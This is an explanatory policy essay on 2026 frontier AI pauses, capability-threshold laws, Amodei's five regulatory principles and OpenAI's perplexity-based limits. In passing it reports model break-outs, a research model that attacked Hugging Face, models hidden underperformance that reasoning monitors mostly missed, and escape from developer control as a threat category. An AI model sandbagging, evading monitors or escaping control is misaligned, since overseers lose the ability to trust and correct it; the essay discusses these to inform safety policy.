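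Developers did make real sacrifices in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

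Amodei backed this up in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, which Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes. Amodei listed the delay of Mythos, very aggressive filters for biology and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included version 3.0, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. Zvi accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of those decisions.

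Amodei also argues that good behavior spreads through competition, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi replies that this is a bad bargain if Anthropic's "top" is inadequate.

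The delays show that developers sometimes slow down even when others can overtake them, which disproves the strongest version of the pessimistic view. The best example is Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld it from the general public even while OpenAI was selling a model about as good at hacking, and no rule required Anthropic to do so.

The fact that nobody forced the companies to pause is also the main reason for caution. They chose when to stop and when to resume, and several of the pauses followed break-outs that had embarrassed them. The delays were also small compared with the pace of progress. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier rate and all progress stopped for six weeks, it would still advance at 2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8 times the earlier rate over a full year.

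Six weeks is still half of a three-month lead, which is a lot to give up voluntarily. Amodei rules out a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment doesn't cover the more likely case, in which safety is achievable but the safeguards need many more months. None of the delays in 2025 and 2026 lasted as long as Anthropic's work on ASL-3.

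## Common thresholds for all developers: laws and proposals

A developer gives up much less by waiting until its safeguards are ready if its competitors have to wait too. The European Union and several American states have laws that require large developers to describe their thresholds. But each developer still chooses its own thresholds, and few authorities can stop a model that passes one without adequate safeguards. On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed common thresholds for the industry.

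### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, completed in July 2025. Of all existing legal texts, the code's safety chapter comes closest to capability-gated deployment. A developer that signs it agrees to:

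- define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached
- describe the safeguards that each tier will require
- leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards
- estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached
- set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers its defenses should stop
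- continue with development, release or use only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable

The code requires a developer to forecast when it will reach the next tier and to list the safeguards that tier needs. A developer needs both to work out when to start building the safeguards, so the code covers lead time better than most company frameworks do. But the developer chooses the tiers, the safety margin and the acceptable risk, and the code doesn't set how early the work must begin. Signing is also optional. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

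Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to block concerns models on the European market, so it would probably not have stopped OpenAI from training the research model that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI never meant to sell that model.

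California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. It must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official can use the law to block a model's deployment.

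New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule. Illinois has taken a similar approach in SB 315.

Requiring companies to publish a framework can discourage ambitious promises. Under SB 53, a company that fails to keep to a strict threshold it set for itself may be breaking the law, so a lenient threshold is safer legally. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't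 game.

The US government has blocked frontier models once, without using a threshold. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government's export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from June 12 to June 30, 2026. So the government can act within days when it has the authority, but developers can't prepare without a written rule.

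### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, none of which is a common threshold. The accord is also voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

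Amodei welcomed the accord but doesn't think it is enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had already asked for a government power to block models in June, when he compared them to airplanes. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes his view that authorities should block or reverse a release if a model fails to meet high safety standards. His November essay extends this to training and internal use. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, nevertheless summarizes his five principles in detail:

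| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release. Companies would disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organizations they license. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access at every frontier company, on the model of bank supervision |
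| A speed limit | A wait, at first of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safeguards, and block models that pass a threshold without them |

The pacing principle would turn the companies' if-then rules into law. The testing principle requires the government to find that a particular model is unacceptably dangerous, but under the pacing principle it only has to find that the model has passed a threshold and that its developer hasn't met the requirements. The danger wouldn't have to be imminent. When the evidence is unclear, the developer would therefore have to keep working on its safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, which is easier to check but would limit a company with excellent safeguards as much as one with none.

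Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for much less a few weeks earlier. In October the company circulated a draft bill that would have let only a federal judge in Washington suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The judge could do so only if there was an *imminent* threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News also reports that the bill would have barred every other agency from suspending a model.

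A court could rarely use a rule like that as a gate. Suppose a model has weak filters and can help novices make a pathogen. The threat may not be imminent until someone is about to use the model, and by then the developer will have released it or a thief will have copied the weights. The pacing principle would apply months earlier, when the model passed the threshold.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, supports many of the proposals in the essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his suggestion that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test. Congress could also start from the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of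 dangerous models.

Amodei calls the speed limit a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait holds development back more when models improve faster. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, its researchers use the previous model for 90 days and the new one for the remaining 30. If AI then speeds up development until a new model arrives every 30 days, the newest model they may use is always about three generations behind the latest.

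At today's pace, the effect would be small. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The example supports him for the next year or so, though the agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei would probably also allow narrow exceptions for work on alignment and security. Companies might stretch these exceptions, because the same research can make a model safer and more capable.

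Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that complied with it could still be sued for harm they caused by carelessness. The October draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure models by perplexity

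OpenAI proposed two principles on the same day. The first would limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improve. The second would let developers pass each successive capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI writes that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

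Amodei would let an agency choose the thresholds. OpenAI suggests a specific measure, perplexity, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for perplexity on November 22 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model predicts text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how good these predictions are on text that the model didn't see in training. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the tokens that actually came next, then

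log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

For example, suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.01) / 4 ≈ 1.15 and the perplexity is e^1.15 ≈ 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

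Pachocki published values for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. He doesn't state which logarithm he uses, so the conversions below assume the natural logarithm, as is usual. The last column gives the geometric average probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
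| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with very large gains in ability. Pachocki thinks this measure will remain useful for longer than benchmarks, which models saturate within a few years. The measure also doesn't depend on how much of the research AI does. He thinks AI could produce a sudden surge of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment research would keep up.

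Perplexity's greatest advantage for capability-gated deployment is that developers can know it early. They can measure it during pre-training, before a model has learned to act as an agent, and can even predict it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the finished model's loss (the same quantity as log-perplexity) from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Testers also don't have to draw out the model's best performance or decide how to count cheating, which made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol so uncertain.

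OpenAI wants the requirements at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people and software can follow what a model is doing and why. Its reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki would hold all developers at the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

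Such a requirement could be demanding. A rule might require monitors to catch 95% of cases where testers tell a model to underperform and hide it. Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning missed most such cases, so under that rule OpenAI could not have gone further without a better method. But OpenAI has not proposed such a figure, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

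### What perplexity can't measure

Developers can't compare their scores directly, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A splits a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while model B splits it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.95. B predicts the text better despite its higher log-perplexity, because its total loss over the text is 200 × 0.95 = 190, while A's is 250 × 0.80 = 200.

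Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests reporting bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits, then by the length of the text in bytes. The result is 0.289 for A and 0.274 for B. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Microsoft's log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, which is close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

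Other companies can't do this yet, and bits per byte would solve only part of the problem. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well and novels less well, so the choice of test text affects the ranking. If the industry agreed on one text, copies could leak into training data and lower everyone's scores. An outside body would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test itself. Zvi thinks scores would be useful even before they are comparable between companies, because they show how fast each company's models are improving.

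More seriously, perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pre-training. A model that reasons for an hour before answering may solve problems it couldn't solve immediately, but its score on the test text stays the same. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, reasoning models appeared and agents became useful. A limit based on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of this progress. It would also give companies a reason to stop pre-training just short of the limit and put their effort into reinforcement learning.

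Some of any text is impossible to predict, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If the minimum is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 0.06 / 0.16, or nearly 38%, of its avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.30, the same step removes only 13%. Equal steps on this scale can therefore represent very different gains in ability.

A score also doesn't show what a model can do. Pachocki concedes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know which will come next. An agency therefore couldn't use a score of 0.70 to choose between stronger biology filters and better sandboxes, but it could use the score to require a full capability assessment before training continues, much as Anthropic once used a fourfold increase in effective compute. Direct tests of biology, hacking and research ability would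 then determine which safeguards the developer needed.

### The objections to common rules

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he warns that policymakers will choose a flawed version unless someone works out the mechanisms now. The criticism is fair to both proposals, though Amodei's is more specific than it may appear. Amodei gives a number of days for the speed limit and, according to HotAir, names CAISI, the government's AI testing center, as the agency that could set thresholds and block models. He doesn't give any thresholds. A law probably shouldn't contain them either, since fixed numbers go out of date, but it could set a deadline for the agency to publish the first set.

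Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected to the September essay, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November essay answers this in principle by adding the power to block. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises the harder problem that outsiders can't see how fast a company is improving its models. From outside, a data center training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground ones. Evaluators inside the companies could see how fast the models are improving, but only where a government can make the companies let them in.

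Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. HotAir argues that few people outside the companies are qualified to audit them, and alleges that many of those who are qualified have ties to Anthropic. It also quotes a critic who noticed that sample legislation from Anthropic covered every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 1% of what a leading model now uses. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher.

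Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. That is true of the pacing principle, because the most capable models would reach a threshold first and their developers would bear the cost of meeting it. It is less true of a duty to commission audits, which a small company with an older kind of model might struggle to afford. Legislators could solve most of this problem by raising the threshold for the duty and exempting companies with little revenue, as California does for its heaviest duties. The shortage of independent auditors is harder to fix, and is a good reason for the government to employ some evaluators itself.

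The most politically influential objection is that an American law would not bind Chinese developers. HotAir reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model published in November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. Trump has also cited the risk of losing America's lead as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. For instance, they train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proven. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it,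 and that delaying releases might not shrink it at all. This weakens the objection considerably, at least for moderate delays. But the estimates depend on how much Chinese companies gain from following, which is hard to observe, and a lead of half a year leaves little room for error.

Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centers abroad, and stopping companies from training on American models without permission. The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that casts doubt on this approach. In the model, when the leader pauses and the country behind keeps racing, the situation is resolved if the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse. Reducing its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If that is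 right, sharing evidence of incidents with China may do more than export controls to get both countries to hold back, although the controls could still provide extra time.

Laws may also come too late. In June Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, while AI could go in that time "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". At a doubling time of four months, capability would grow 64-fold in two years. In remarks quoted by The Indian Express, he says companies should set common standards voluntarily in the meantime, with embedded evaluators to verify them. He adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competitors that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, so he has asked for a waiver. Congress could grant one in a much shorter bill than a full licensing system would need.

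Other critics think any threshold is too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project give the best argument for something this strict. According to Common Dreams, they think regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, and that companies would then continue as before, but with official approval.

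Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be safe. His point about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a pause that includes them, and Zvi would like him to say whether he would support one. A ban also has a measurement problem, since somebody has to decide when a system surpasses human abilities. Legislators could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting the threshold far below that point, but they would also prohibit many useful models that pose little danger.

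A strict threshold can have the same effect as a ban. If an agency required developers to show that they could monitor a model reliably, and none could, all would have to stop there until somebody found a way. The agency would have to keep that requirement while some of the world's most valuable companies lobbied against it. Anthropic's October draft shows what they might ask for instead.
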